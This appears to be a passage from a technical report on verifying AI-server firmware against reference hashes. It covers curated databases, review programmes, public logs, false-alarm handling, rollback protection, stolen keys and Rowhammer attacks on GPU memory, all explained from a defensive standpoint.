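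Growth over time is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smaller figure appears in the later document. Eclypsium (2026) reported over 30 million binaries in March 2026, while the proposal that gives 15 million mentions a presidential memorandum signed in June. Either the two figures cover different things or the proposal repeats an old number. The March announcement also describes the binaries as "analyzed", not as known to be good, and they presumably include some bad files, since the company looks for malware.

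None of these documents gives a breakdown by accelerator. The specifications page lists "graphics firmware", which could include ordinary display cards, as a category without a number. It tells readers to contact the company for a list of supported hardware. Eclypsium (2024) began its AI coverage with NVIDIA products such as the H100 and said it planned to add other accelerators. The 2026 proposal mentions Google's TPUs once but does not explain which TPU firmware Eclypsium can check or how it would get the reference values.

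A database with millions of entries may still be of little use to a particular operator. A data centre with 20 device models needs entries only for those models' firmware releases, and a few hundred accurate ones might cover them all. Before buying, the operator should ask which releases and components the database covers for each model, how the curator obtained each value, and how soon new releases appear.

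A favourable result from Eclypsium also depends on more than a database match. According to Techzine's *Blind trust in hardware vendors is always a bad idea*, the platform checks whether firmware matches the maker's version, whether the device shows signs of an attack, and whether its hardware has changed since it was last checked. Customers can see the detail behind each verdict and should use it to find out whether the platform matched the firmware or only found nothing suspicious.

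#### The chance of an accidental match

A larger database does not noticeably increase the risk that an altered image will match an entry by chance. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. With 30 million different hashes in the database, the probability that an unrelated image matches one of them is:

```
30,000,000 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰
```

The chance that an altered image accidentally matches a database entry is about 3 in 10⁷⁰. Even if operators checked a billion altered images, the chance of any accidental match would be about 3 in 10⁶¹. A wrong result will almost certainly come from a mistake in curation or a gap in coverage. For example, the curator may have labelled a file wrongly, accepted a malicious image, left a dangerous release on the list, or never obtained the release in question.

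### If an attacker changes the database

Someone who can write to the database can add the hash of a malicious image without having to break the hash function. That image will then pass the check wherever operators use the database. Deleting good entries is easier to notice, because clean machines start to fail the check. An attacker could also give a customer an old copy of the database, in which a release the curator has since withdrawn is still listed as good.

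An attacker may not have to break in if they can persuade the curator to accept a malicious release. Makers log in to LVFS's upload site with a username and password. LVFS then checks the information supplied with each file and signs the file with its own key. If an attacker used a maker's account to upload a file, LVFS's signature would show that the file had passed through LVFS, but not that the maker had sent it. A device that checks the maker's own signature may still refuse to install the file.

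Running such a service securely also takes enough staff. It's FOSS reports that LVFS has one full-time developer, Richard Hughes, with no backup maintainer and no dedicated security response team. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that Dell, HP, Lenovo and NVIDIA had joined LVFS as Premier Members, which may help relieve the staff shortage.

A curator can make tampering harder by requiring two people to approve each entry and signing each edition of the database with a key kept offline. The signed edition should include an expiry date, so that nobody can keep serving an old copy. None of this helps if both approvers are dishonest or mistaken.

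An operator can also require a match in both the maker's manifest and the third party's collection. This protects against a break-in at either one, but only if they got their values independently. If the curator downloads files from the maker's site, an attacker who replaces a file there before the download may corrupt the collection too. If the attacker replaces the file after the download, the curator's older copy can still be valuable evidence.

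Like NVIDIA's verification services, a third party's database can reveal information about its customers. Someone who stole a record of their lookups could use it to find data centres with vulnerable devices. Eclypsium offers a version that runs on the customer's premises, which could keep this information in-house.

### Checking the curator

Brian Dunphy, Eclypsium's vice-president of products, told Techzine, "Blind trust is bad no matter who it's with." The same applies to trust in a database's curator, so customers need some way to check the entries.

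The simplest way for a curator to let customers check entries is to keep the maker's signed manifest with each one and pass it on. The customer can then check the maker's signature and compare the manifest's values with those in the database. A curator who altered a value would need the maker's private key to hide the change. This works only for makers that sign manifests, and a third party's collection is most needed for devices whose makers don't.

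NIST lists Eclypsium's scanner and analytics service among the products in a government demonstration project on verifying new computers. Companies joined by submitting their products in response to a public notice. Their participation shows that NIST's team could use the products in an example system, but it doesn't show that anyone audited Eclypsium's database.

#### Reproducible builds

A signed manifest links a hash to a maker, but not to human-readable source code. Reproducible builds provide that link. The maker publishes the source code, the build instructions and the exact versions of its build tools. Other people then build the firmware themselves, and if the build is reproducible, they get the same bytes and therefore the same hash.

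Most build processes need changes before someone else can rebuild the firmware and get the same hash. They may insert the current time, a folder name or a random value into the output, any of which changes the hash. The maker also has to keep its signature separate from the code it covers, because nobody else has the key needed to reproduce the signature.

If several independent groups build the firmware from source and get the same hash as the maker, that rules out an attack that tampered only with the maker's build machine. But every build will reproduce a flaw or backdoor in the source code, and if everyone used the same compromised compiler, they would all get the same bad result.

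The method is practical for open designs such as Caliptra and OpenBMC, whose source code is public. It is rarely available for GPU firmware because the makers keep the source code secret. A maker could still let an outside laboratory rebuild the firmware under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement that the hashes matched. Customers would then have to trust the laboratory, but they would no longer be relying only on the maker.

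### Independent review through S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has a programme for reviewing firmware whose source code is secret. The OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., lets a device maker show its source code to one approved reviewer instead of to every large customer.

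The maker chooses the reviewer, and the two agree on the attacks that the review will consider. There are three levels:

- Scope 1 covers the source code and architecture, including secure boot, leftover debugging features and passwords written into the code.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, such as those around a trusted execution environment.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, including fault injection of the kind that broke AMD's secure processors.

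The maker fixes the problems that the reviewer finds, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The reviewer then signs a short machine-readable report that summarises the review's scope, lists vulnerabilities with a severity score for each, and identifies the exact firmware version by its hash. The detailed report usually stays confidential.

A curator can use that hash to attach the review to the right entry in a reference database, and an operator could then accept only reviewed releases. OCP publishes the short reports in a public repository. For example, the repository includes the short report by NCC Group, an approved reviewer, for both Caliptra's permanent code and its replaceable firmware.

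*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), by three NCC Group specialists, explains that the S.A.F.E. programme does not pass or fail firmware, so a report does not mean that the firmware passed. Yet the Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* says that a device becomes an "approved product", with a logo, once the reviewer submits the report. A buyer who sees the logo therefore still needs to read the report.

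The maker also has considerable control over what is published. Kondziela and colleagues say that nothing from a review becomes public unless the maker asks for it. If a vulnerability will take long to fix, the maker can omit it from the report or delay the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. The reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the maker has supplied too little information. OCP can suspend reviewers who lose control of a signing key or endorse firmware with built-in passwords. It also does not allow the company under review to control its reviewer.

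Each report identifies one build, so it may not cover the firmware in a real server. For example, AMI (formerly American Megatrends) completed a review of the Community Edition of its MegaRAC BMC firmware in 2024. But the Trusted Computing Group notes that many computer makers license firmware and then modify it. If a server maker has modified MegaRAC, the modified image will have a different hash, and the published review will not apply directly.

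OCP's framework requires a review of every production version. Follow-up reviews can focus on the changes, which lowers the cost, but a maker that releases GPU firmware every few weeks may still struggle to keep up. The framework also doesn't list rebuilding the firmware among the reviewer's main tasks. Unless the reviewer rebuilds it anyway, customers have to trust the maker's claim that the reviewed source code produced the image with the reported hash.

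OCP added a set of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. in January 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, they include firmware measurements that a customer can request through SPDM and protection against rollback. Reviewers can now check a device against these requirements as well as look for flaws. If a device falls short, the reviewer explains whether it is secure anyway, so a buyer still has to make a judgement.

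### Public logs

Reviews and rebuilt firmware help people judge an individual entry. A public append-only log lets them check that the curator has shown everyone the same entries and has not secretly changed an old one. Web browsers already use such logs to help expose wrongly issued certificates.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one hash remains, called the root. The curator signs and publishes the root. With eight entries, these steps connect entry 3 to the root:

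```
h3    = H(entry 3)
h34   = H(h3 || h4)
h1234 = H(h12 || h34)
root  = H(h1234 || h5678)
```

A verifier that has entry 3 can compute h3 itself. It needs only three more hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, to calculate the root and compare it with the published one. This is an inclusion proof. Each additional hash in the proof allows the log to be twice as large, so for 30 million entries the number is:

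```
⌈log₂(30,000,000)⌉ = 25
```

With SHA-256, those 25 hashes take up 800 bytes, so an operator can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the other 30 million.

A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, in the same order. If the curator edits or deletes an entry, anyone who kept yesterday's root can detect the change. The curator might still show a false log to one customer and the real one to everyone else. To guard against this, customers can compare the roots they have received, or accept only roots that several independent organisations have also signed.

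#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a log like this for Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 to process AI requests from Apple devices on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurements of every production software release in a public log. Before a device sends a request, it checks the server's signed measurements and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. Apple has also promised to make the software images available to researchers within 90 days of logging a release.

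The log makes a targeted change much harder to hide. Suppose Apple wanted to run a special version on a few servers to read one customer's requests. The customer's phone would not use those servers unless Apple logged the version, and researchers could then see an unexplained release and ask for the image.

The log would not stop Apple from openly logging a malicious release. Phones would accept that release immediately, while researchers might have to wait up to 90 days for the image and would then still have to find the malicious code in it. The log also would not help against an attacker who had extracted a server's signing key and could forge that server's measurements.

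#### A log for a third party's collection

A company like Eclypsium could publish a log of its entries without revealing the firmware, because the log needs only hashes and labels. Customers could then check that they had all received the same answer about a release, and makers could search the log for entries that wrongly carried their names. Eclypsium's descriptions of its database do not mention such a log. Its value would depend on makers and researchers checking it, since an entry with a false label could otherwise remain for years.

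The curator would also need a separate way to announce withdrawals. Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log, so a withdrawal has to appear as a new entry, and the old entry's inclusion proof remains valid. A verifier that checked only the 25 hashes would accept a withdrawn release, so the verifier also needs a recent signed list of withdrawals. It should refuse to give a verdict if that list is too old.

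## What does a failed match tell the operator?

A failed match means the device supplied a value that the verifier does not accept. An attack can cause this, but so can a repair, a missing database entry or a mistake in the database. Treating every failure as an attack will waste time on healthy machines, but an operator who gets used to dismissing failures may miss a real implant.

A plain "pass" or "fail" hides differences that matter to the operator. A check should distinguish four outcomes:

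| Outcome | What the check found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known good | The value matches a release that the operator accepts | A GPU running a current VBIOS |
| Known bad | The value matches a release that the database marks as withdrawn, vulnerable or malicious | A network card running a recalled release |
| Unknown | The value is readable but matches no entry | A release that nobody has added to the database |
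| Unreadable | The verifier could not get usable evidence | A GPU that does not respond in time |

*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, makes similar distinctions. It defines four tiers of verdict: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. "Contraindicated" means the verifier considers the device "explicitly untrustworthy". "None" means it makes no judgement, and separate codes show whether the evidence was insufficient, the verifier could not interpret part of it, or the verifier malfunctioned.

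NVIDIA's remote service has separate error codes for a manifest that does not exist, a manifest that it failed to download and a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked. NVIDIA's manifests list only acceptable values, so a failed match shows that a value is unknown, and only a revoked manifest shows that a value is known to be bad.

Operators should not ignore devices whose firmware they cannot read. An attacker whose firmware would fail the comparison could stop the device from responding, and that firmware would keep running if the operator allowed unresponsive devices to stay in service.

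### The Hopper memory repair

One well-documented false alarm involves NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which use HBM3, a fast type of memory divided into channels. To avoid unnecessary returns, NVIDIA introduced a repair for certain GPUs with faulty channels. The repair takes place during the diagnostic tests that come before a return, and programs fuses in the GPU to switch off the faulty channels permanently. The GPU then continues to work normally.

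The repair also changes measurements that the verifier checks. According to NVIDIA, drivers before r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation with a measurement mismatch even though nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA lists five affected driver releases:

- 550.54.14
- 550.54.15
- 550.90.07
- 550.90.12
- 550.113

The title of NVIDIA's advisory gives the range as r550.0 to r550.90.12, so an operator who read only the title would miss 550.113.

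NVIDIA advises customers to upgrade to r550.127.05 or later. If a GPU fails the check before the upgrade, NVIDIA advises them to show their security team the advisory as confirmation that a known hardware change caused the failure, not a breach. But the advisory can't confirm this for a particular GPU, because it doesn't identify the affected measurements or explain how to tell whether a GPU has had the repair. A tampered GPU running driver 550.90.07 could produce the same error message.

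A better test is to save the failed report, upgrade the driver and repeat the check. If the GPU then passes, the repair is a likely explanation, especially if maintenance records show that the GPU went through diagnostics. If it still fails, the operator needs another explanation. Saving the report first matters because the upgrade also replaces the firmware that the driver loads, which could remove evidence of an attack.

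### Other innocent causes

| Cause | Why an untampered device fails | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A server maker's custom build | The database lists only the standard firmware or settings | Reference values from the server maker |
| Pre-release or emergency firmware | The maker has not published a manifest, or has put it on hold | Confirmation from the maker |
| An interrupted or partial update | The device has components from two releases | Completing the update |
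| The wrong manifest | The verifier used values for another version or board | Comparing the full identifiers |
| A withdrawn manifest | The maker no longer vouches for a genuine release | Moving to a supported release |
| A faulty reference value | The maker or curator recorded the wrong number | A correction from the maker |
| A temporary state | The device started in an unusual mode | A full restart in production mode |

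A withdrawn manifest is innocent only in the sense that nobody tampered with the device. The release may still have a serious flaw.

Custom settings can cause a failed match even when the code is standard. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows that the ConnectX-8 network card reports a hash of its "OEM Platform FW Configuration", meaning firmware settings for a particular server maker's platform. Two server makers could therefore sell the same card with the same code but different measurements.

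A verifier can easily choose the wrong manifest because the identifiers are so specific. One ConnectX-7 identifier on the IETF wiki includes the firmware version, the label "LTS" and what appears to be the card's order code, MCX713104AC-ADA. A verifier that searched only for the version number could pick a manifest for another card.

Sometimes a check fails because the right manifest doesn't exist. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a prospective buyer of an H200 (another Hopper GPU) noted that NVIDIA's service had a manifest for a newer VBIOS version but not for an older one. A GPU with the older VBIOS would have failed the check even if it had come straight from the factory.

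A match can also fail because the published reference value is not the value that the hardware should report. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its GB200 systems describes a manifest whose value for measurement 4 comes from a field in the GPU's certificate. The GPU combines that value with other information before reporting measurement 4, so a verifier that compared the manifest's value directly with the reported one would reject healthy GPUs.

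An update can also fail and leave the previous firmware version in place. In release 1.3.2 for the GB200, for example, NVIDIA's recovery package for GPU firmware may fail an integrity check.

#### An unexplained failure at index 9

Some failures are hard to explain even with detailed results. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a cloud customer, lripoll96 (2026), reported that an H100 on Google Cloud failed attestation after the virtual machine rebooted. It failed on 19 February, passed on 1 March after a fresh start, and failed again on 2 March after an automatic reboot. Further reboots didn't fix the problem, but fully stopping and starting the virtual machine did.

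The signatures, certificates, nonce and versions were correct. Only the value at index 9 was wrong, and it was the same wrong value both times. That rules out random corruption but not malware, because an implant could also produce the same value every time.

The customer's virtual machine stopped and started on a daily schedule, so Google may have assigned it a different GPU each time. If two GPUs had reported the same wrong value, a shared cause such as the way Google's hosts handle a reboot would be more likely than an implant. The customer could have checked whether the GPU had changed by comparing identifiers, but the report doesn't include them.

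### Mismatches on 73,000 Macs

*The Apple of Your EFI* (Smith and Bruienne, 2017), a study by the security company Duo Security's research team, Duo Labs, measured firmware mismatches using data from 73,324 Macs in use at a range of organisations. Apple supplied firmware updates together with operating system updates, so the researchers could work out which firmware version each Mac should have had.

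They found 2,282 Macs with a different version, which they reported as 4.2 per cent. It is unclear which total they used. The paper says the comparison covered 65,853 Macs, which would give 3.5 per cent, but 4.2 per cent fits another total in the paper, 54,744.

The mismatches were very unevenly spread. Of the 2,190 late-2015 21.5-inch iMacs, 941 (43 per cent) had the wrong version, and these made up about two-fifths of all the mismatches. Smith and Bruienne could not establish the causes, but they concluded from the clustering that firmware updates were failing in some way and that user error could not explain everything. For example, one method of installing the operating system from another computer left the old firmware in place. The results surprised the administrators because their management software had not warned them.

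The study compared version numbers, not hashes, so it could not have detected an altered image that kept its version number, like the one in the Cloudborne experiment. The mismatches it did find were generally older Apple releases, which a good hash database would list as outdated. The 4.2 per cent is therefore evidence of how often updates failed unnoticed, not of how often a hash check would find an unknown image.

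The researchers also found that an Apple security update from March 2017 mistakenly included more than 40 firmware files that were older than those in the previous update. Macs refuse to install older firmware, so this probably did little direct harm. But an operator who took the expected versions from that update would have flagged Macs with newer, safer firmware.

Mac firmware updates have since become "thoroughly reliable", according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025), so the 2017 rate is out of date even for Macs. It applies even less to AI servers, which contain firmware from many companies. Smith and Bruienne expected ordinary PCs to have worse problems than Macs because their firmware also comes from many companies. runZero's 2026 scan covered more machines, but it counted BMCs with known vulnerabilities, not firmware mismatches.

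### The chance that an alert is an attack

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operator checks 400,000 components. One contains an implant, which returns an unknown value, and 0.5 per cent of the clean components also return unknown values:

```
false alarms                        = 399,999 × 0.005 ≈ 2,000
total alerts                        = 2,000 + 1       = 2,001
chance that an alert is the implant = 1 / 2,001       ≈ 0.05%
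```

An unknown value is therefore weak evidence of tampering by itself. It is still useful because it raises the chance that a given component contains the implant from 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

Now suppose the operator tests the 2,001 flagged components in another way. This test also detects the implant and gives a false alarm for 0.5 per cent of clean components, but for unrelated reasons:

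```
false alarms in both tests          = 2,000 × 0.005 = 10
chance that an alert is the implant = 1 / (10 + 1)  ≈ 9%
```

The operator now has 11 components to investigate, few enough for an engineer to examine each one closely.

This improvement depends on the two tests being independent. If both use the same database, a release missing from it will fail both, and the operator will still have 2,001 alerts. If one-fifth of the false alarms recur, 400 will remain, and the chance that a given alert is the real implant will be only 1 in 401. The second test may also miss the implant. If it detects 90 per cent of implants, the operator has a one in ten chance of clearing the compromised component.

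Real false alarms are often easier to sort than those in the example because many share a cause, as the iMacs did. If 1,500 alerts involve the same device model and the same hash, one answer from the maker might explain them all. The operator should still examine a few of those devices directly, since an attacker who altered a whole shipment would also produce identical hashes.

### Investigating a mismatch

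NVIDIA advises users whose measurements don't match to reset the GPU, reload the driver and repeat the check. If the GPU fails again, they should stop using it and tell the machine's owner. This is a reasonable way to deal with a temporary fault, but a reset can also erase malicious code that exists only in memory. An operator who wants to find the cause should collect evidence before changing anything:

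1. Stop sending new work to the machine. Save the signed report, the manifests and the logs, then repeat the check with a fresh nonce and without a reset. If the verifier was at fault, the GPU may now pass.
2. Look at the other fields in the result. NVIDIA's also show whether the verifier fetched each manifest, so they can reveal a missing or wrong one within minutes.
3. Compare the device with others that have the same board, firmware, driver and settings. If they all report the same unexpected value, suspect the reference value or a problem with the shipment. If only one differs, check its repair history and settings before assuming an attack.
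4. Read the stored firmware by a route that doesn't depend on the suspect device, preferably straight from the flash chip. Keep the copy and its hash for analysis.
5. Reset the device and check it again. If it still fails, reinstall a trusted release and repeat the check.

NVIDIA found that a full read of the flash chip for Grace, the main processor in GB200 systems, took an hour, which is acceptable for 11 suspect devices but not for 2,001. A GPU can also still have bad firmware when the copy in its flash is clean, because some of its firmware comes with the driver.

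Reinstalling firmware can also be difficult. A reply in *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, tells an H100 owner to contact the company that sold them the GPU for help with the update. Operators may also be unable to return to the last release they trusted. NVIDIA does not support downgrading its HGX Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier when customers use its Secure AI features.

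After installing firmware, the operator needs a new measurement from a component that the suspect firmware doesn't control. A message that the installation succeeded is not enough, because the iLOBleed implant faked such a message. If the device still fails with supported firmware in production mode, NVIDIA recommends replacing it.

Cloud customers can repeat the check, save the report and request another GPU, but they need the provider to read the flash or reinstall the firmware. Before giving up the original GPU, they should record its identifier so that the provider can find it and they can recognise it if they are assigned it again.

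### Blocking the machine or raising an alert

Some large cloud companies automatically block machines that fail these checks. A Google Cloud machine can decrypt its credentials only if its boot measurements satisfy Google's policy, so a machine that starts the wrong software gets no work until an automated system repairs it. Microsoft checks Azure's host machines before allowing them to handle customers' data or workloads.

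Blocking works well there because each company controls the software on its hosts and knows which values to expect. An operator with accelerators and network cards from several makers is likely to see more unknown values. In the illustration, if each server had 20 components and the false alarms were spread at random, the share of servers with at least one would be:

```
1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%
```

The 400,000 components would fill 20,000 servers, so automatic blocking would remove about 1,900 servers, which few operators could accept. Koch names high availability as one of the design constraints on Google's attestation system in the talk *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*.

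Alerting keeps the servers running but leaves any implant active during the investigation. If C is the loss from blocking one server and H is the loss from leaving the implant active, blocking all 1,900 servers is worthwhile only if H is more than about 1,900 times C. After the second test, at most 11 servers are still suspect, so H needs to be only about 11 times C. The theft of a valuable AI model could justify blocking all 1,900, whereas the loss of one routine computing job probably wouldn't justify blocking even 11.

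Operators can also restrict a device without refusing it altogether. Voit and colleagues, for example, mention limiting its connection. A data centre could let a server with an unknown value finish its current job, keep sensitive work away from it, and isolate it if a second test also fails. It could give an unreadable device a short time to recover before treating it the same way.

Firmware that the database marks as malicious justifies immediate blocking, because the match is specific evidence of an attack. A genuine release with a known flaw may need only a prompt update, unless attackers are already using the flaw. No job is running on a server before it enters service or passes to a new tenant, so blocking it then causes little disruption and operators can be much stricter.

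## What can still be wrong when every hash matches?

An AI server may still be unsafe even if it passes every check, nobody has forged or relayed its evidence, and every entry in the reference database is correct. The operator then knows that each measured component started with firmware that its maker released. But the release may have a flaw, or the maker may have signed something malicious. An attacker may also have changed the machine after the measurement, or tampered with a part that nobody measures.

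### Genuine firmware with a flaw

A matching hash identifies a release but doesn't show whether the release is secure. In a September 2026 talk about NVIDIA's GA100 chip, researchers described a genuine, signed microcode module with a flaw that let them lift product restrictions. A complete list of NVIDIA's genuine releases would include that module.

Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* describes a vulnerability, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers. An attacker could exploit such flaws remotely to install a persistent backdoor, then control all the software on the server, including AI models and their training data. The BMC's hash would stop matching only if the attacker changed the image, so an attacker who only copied a model might never cause a mismatch.

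A release listed as good can also turn out to be unsafe, even though its hash hasn't changed. In September 2026 Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain extra privileges. A curator could reasonably have listed the affected releases as good before anyone knew about the flaws, but their hashes needed a warning afterwards.

The database should label each release with its known vulnerabilities and the version that fixes them. When a maker announces a new flaw, an operator who has recorded every machine's measurements can immediately list the machines that need an update. These labels can't help with a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

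#### Stopping a return to the old release

Updating a machine is not enough if an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable release. BlackLotus, Windows boot malware that the security company ESET analysed in March 2023, similarly brought its own copy of an old Microsoft boot program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not revoked the old copies, so Secure Boot still accepted their signatures. Those copies would also have matched a plain list of genuine hashes, but a list that marked them as vulnerable could have exposed them.

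A verifier can enforce a minimum version, but it only judges the device after the old release has started. A barrier inside the device can stop the release from running at all. The maker puts a security version number, v, inside each signed image, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept, m, in fuses or a protected counter:

```
run the image only if v ≥ m
after accepting a new release, set m = max(m, v)
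```

Suppose release A has the number 3. Release B fixes a serious flaw, so it has the number 4. Release C adds only new features, so it also has the number 4. A device that has accepted C will refuse A but can still go back to B. An attacker cannot change A's number without breaking its signature.

The barrier also prevents an honest operator from returning to A if B turns out to be unreliable, so some makers let the operator decide when to raise the minimum. That is useful during testing, but an operator who never raises the minimum has no protection. The operator should therefore check m as well as the installed version.

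### Malicious firmware with a valid signature

In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, and published stolen files. Binarly, a firmware security company, found private keys among them. Some were for signing firmware updates for 57 MSI products. Others were for Intel Boot Guard, which verifies the first part of a computer's boot firmware, and affected 116 products.

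The Boot Guard keys are the harder problem because a computer maker can't switch existing machines to a new key. It permanently stores a hash of its public key in each machine's fuses. Anyone with the matching private key can sign boot firmware that those machines will accept for as long as they remain in use.

A list of hashes resists a stolen key better than a signature check because it accepts far fewer images:

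| Check | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Signature | Anything that anyone signs with the key, now or later |
| Hash list | Only the releases on the list |

If an attacker signed a malicious image with one of MSI's keys, the signature would be valid, but the image's hash would not be on the list of known-good hashes.

This protection works only if the thief cannot change the list. If the maker signs its manifests with the same key as its firmware, the thief can sign a manifest that lists the malicious image. Makers should use separate keys, and operators should get manifests from a trusted source instead of accepting any file with a valid signature. The measurement must also come from code that the thief cannot replace using the stolen key.

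The malicious image will still start, because secure boot accepts its signature. An operator can limit the damage by withholding work, passwords and model decryption keys until the server passes the hash check.

#### When the maker signs the attacker's code

Checking firmware against the maker's hash list won't detect malicious code that an attacker has inserted into the maker's own build. In 2020 attackers did this to SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. The company unknowingly signed an update containing a backdoor, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. This was ordinary software, but an attacker could tamper with a firmware build in the same way, and every infected device would then match the maker's manifest.

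Rebuilding the firmware independently can expose a compromised build machine, and reviewing the source code may find a backdoor in the code itself. An operator can also wait a few weeks before approving a release, in case someone else finds a problem. But the SolarWinds update was available for about nine months before anyone publicly exposed the backdoor, so a short delay would not have helped. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched, so it makes more sense for a release that only adds features than for an urgent security fix.

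### Changes after the measurement

A measurement describes a device at one moment, but the operator relies on it later. Computer scientists call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

On a GPU, the time since the last firmware check can be as long as the job. NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event". Later requests to the model therefore do not have to wait for another check, but by the end of a three-month job, the customer is relying on three-month-old evidence.

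Matching hashes may be out of date, and asking for another report may not update them. A fresh nonce proves that the device has just signed the report, but the firmware hashes in it may date from the last time the device started. If so, the device will keep returning the same values until it restarts, even if an attacker has since altered the running code. A buyer should ask the maker which values the device measures again while it is running.

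Repeated measurements can also miss a temporary change. Suppose a device measures its running firmware once a day, and an attacker installs an implant for ten minutes at a random time. The chance that a measurement catches it is:

```
10 / (24 × 60) ≈ 0.7%
```

An attacker who knows when measurements happen can avoid detection by removing the implant just before each one. Random timing prevents this, but a brief attack will still usually go undetected.

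#### Recording the last change

Ivan De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues addressed this gap, usually abbreviated TOCTOU, in their 2021 paper *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*. They defined a stronger goal than an accurate snapshot, in which the verifier can also tell how long the device's program memory has remained unchanged.

Their design, RATA, adds a small hardware monitor to a simple microcontroller. The monitor records when anyone last changed the program memory, and software cannot alter the record. The device includes the record in its authenticated report. Let t₀ be the time of the last successful check and t_c the time of the last change. The verifier can conclude that the device has kept the same good code since t₀ if:

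```
the current hash matches the reference value
and t_c ≤ t₀
```

If t_c is later than t₀, somebody changed the memory between the checks. The current code may be good, but the verifier can't tell what the memory held before the change. An attacker who installs an implant and then restores the original code leaves this trace.

Simple devices often lack a clock that an attacker cannot alter, so one version of RATA uses the verifier's challenges to mark time. The researchers also formally verified the design, proving mathematically that the monitor has the required properties.

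RATA was built for small devices with one fixed program, so it would need substantial changes to work on a GPU. A GPU's memory changes constantly, so RATA's monitor would have to watch only the regions that hold firmware. RATA also wouldn't catch an attacker who makes good code do the wrong thing without changing it.

Operators can already use simpler remedies. They can choose devices that lock their firmware's memory after loading it, restart and check each server between tenants, and issue credentials that expire. For example, if a model's decryption key works for only a day, the server has to pass the check again to get the next one. If the device measures its firmware only when it starts, the operator should restart it before that check.

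### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Some attacks alter a running model without changing any firmware. One example exploits Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, which store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program reads the same rows rapidly and repeatedly, it can disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits that it has no permission to change.

University of Toronto researchers demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GPUHammer, published in 2025. They flipped a single bit in the exponent of one of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to the university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The model's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, according to Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*.

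One bit can do this much damage because the exponent sets a number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768:

```
            sign  exponent  fraction
0.5          0     01110    0000000000
32,768       0     11110    0000000000
```

The enormous value then swamps the others in the model's calculations.

Researchers went further in 2026 and used flipped bits to take over the host. The GeForge attack changes the tables that the GPU uses to find data in its memory. This gives the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory and then to the host's. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a report that GeForge gave the attacker full control of a machine containing an RTX 3060.

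GPUBreach, another attack from the University of Toronto, also corrupts these tables. It exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the host, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach.

| Attack | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | RTX A6000 | One flipped bit ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge, 2026 | RTX 3060 | 1,171 flipped bits, and control of the host |
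| GeForge, 2026 | RTX 6000 | 202 flipped bits |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | RTX A6000 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | RTX A6000 | Control of the host despite error correction |

All of these GPUs use GDDR6 memory and are for workstations or home computers. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM instead, and the GPUHammer team found no bit flips when they tested an A100, which also uses HBM. That is reassuring, but a different pattern of reads might still cause flips. The risk is more immediate for operators who rent out RTX A6000s.

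NVIDIA's recommended defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. ECC typically corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. It stopped GPUHammer's single-bit flips, but the researchers found that it slows AI tasks by up to 10 per cent and uses about 6 per cent of the memory. The Hacker News reports that GPUThor defeats ECC on the RTX A6000. ECC is still worth using because it makes attacks harder, but operators should no longer treat it as sufficient on that GPU.

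The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, so operators can reduce the risk by not letting customers share one. This prevents one customer from flipping bits in another's model, but it does not stop a customer with a dedicated GPU from attacking the host.

A firmware check can't detect the flipped bits because the firmware remains genuine. A better test is to hash the model's weights in GPU memory from time to time and compare the result with a hash taken when the model was loaded. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes at least:

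```
80 / 3,350 ≈ 0.024 seconds
```

Computing the hash would take longer, but an occasional check should still be practical. The method suits a model that is answering questions, whose weights should stay fixed, but not one in training, because its weights keep changing. The attacker also must not control the program that computes the hash.

### Tampering outside the measured firmware

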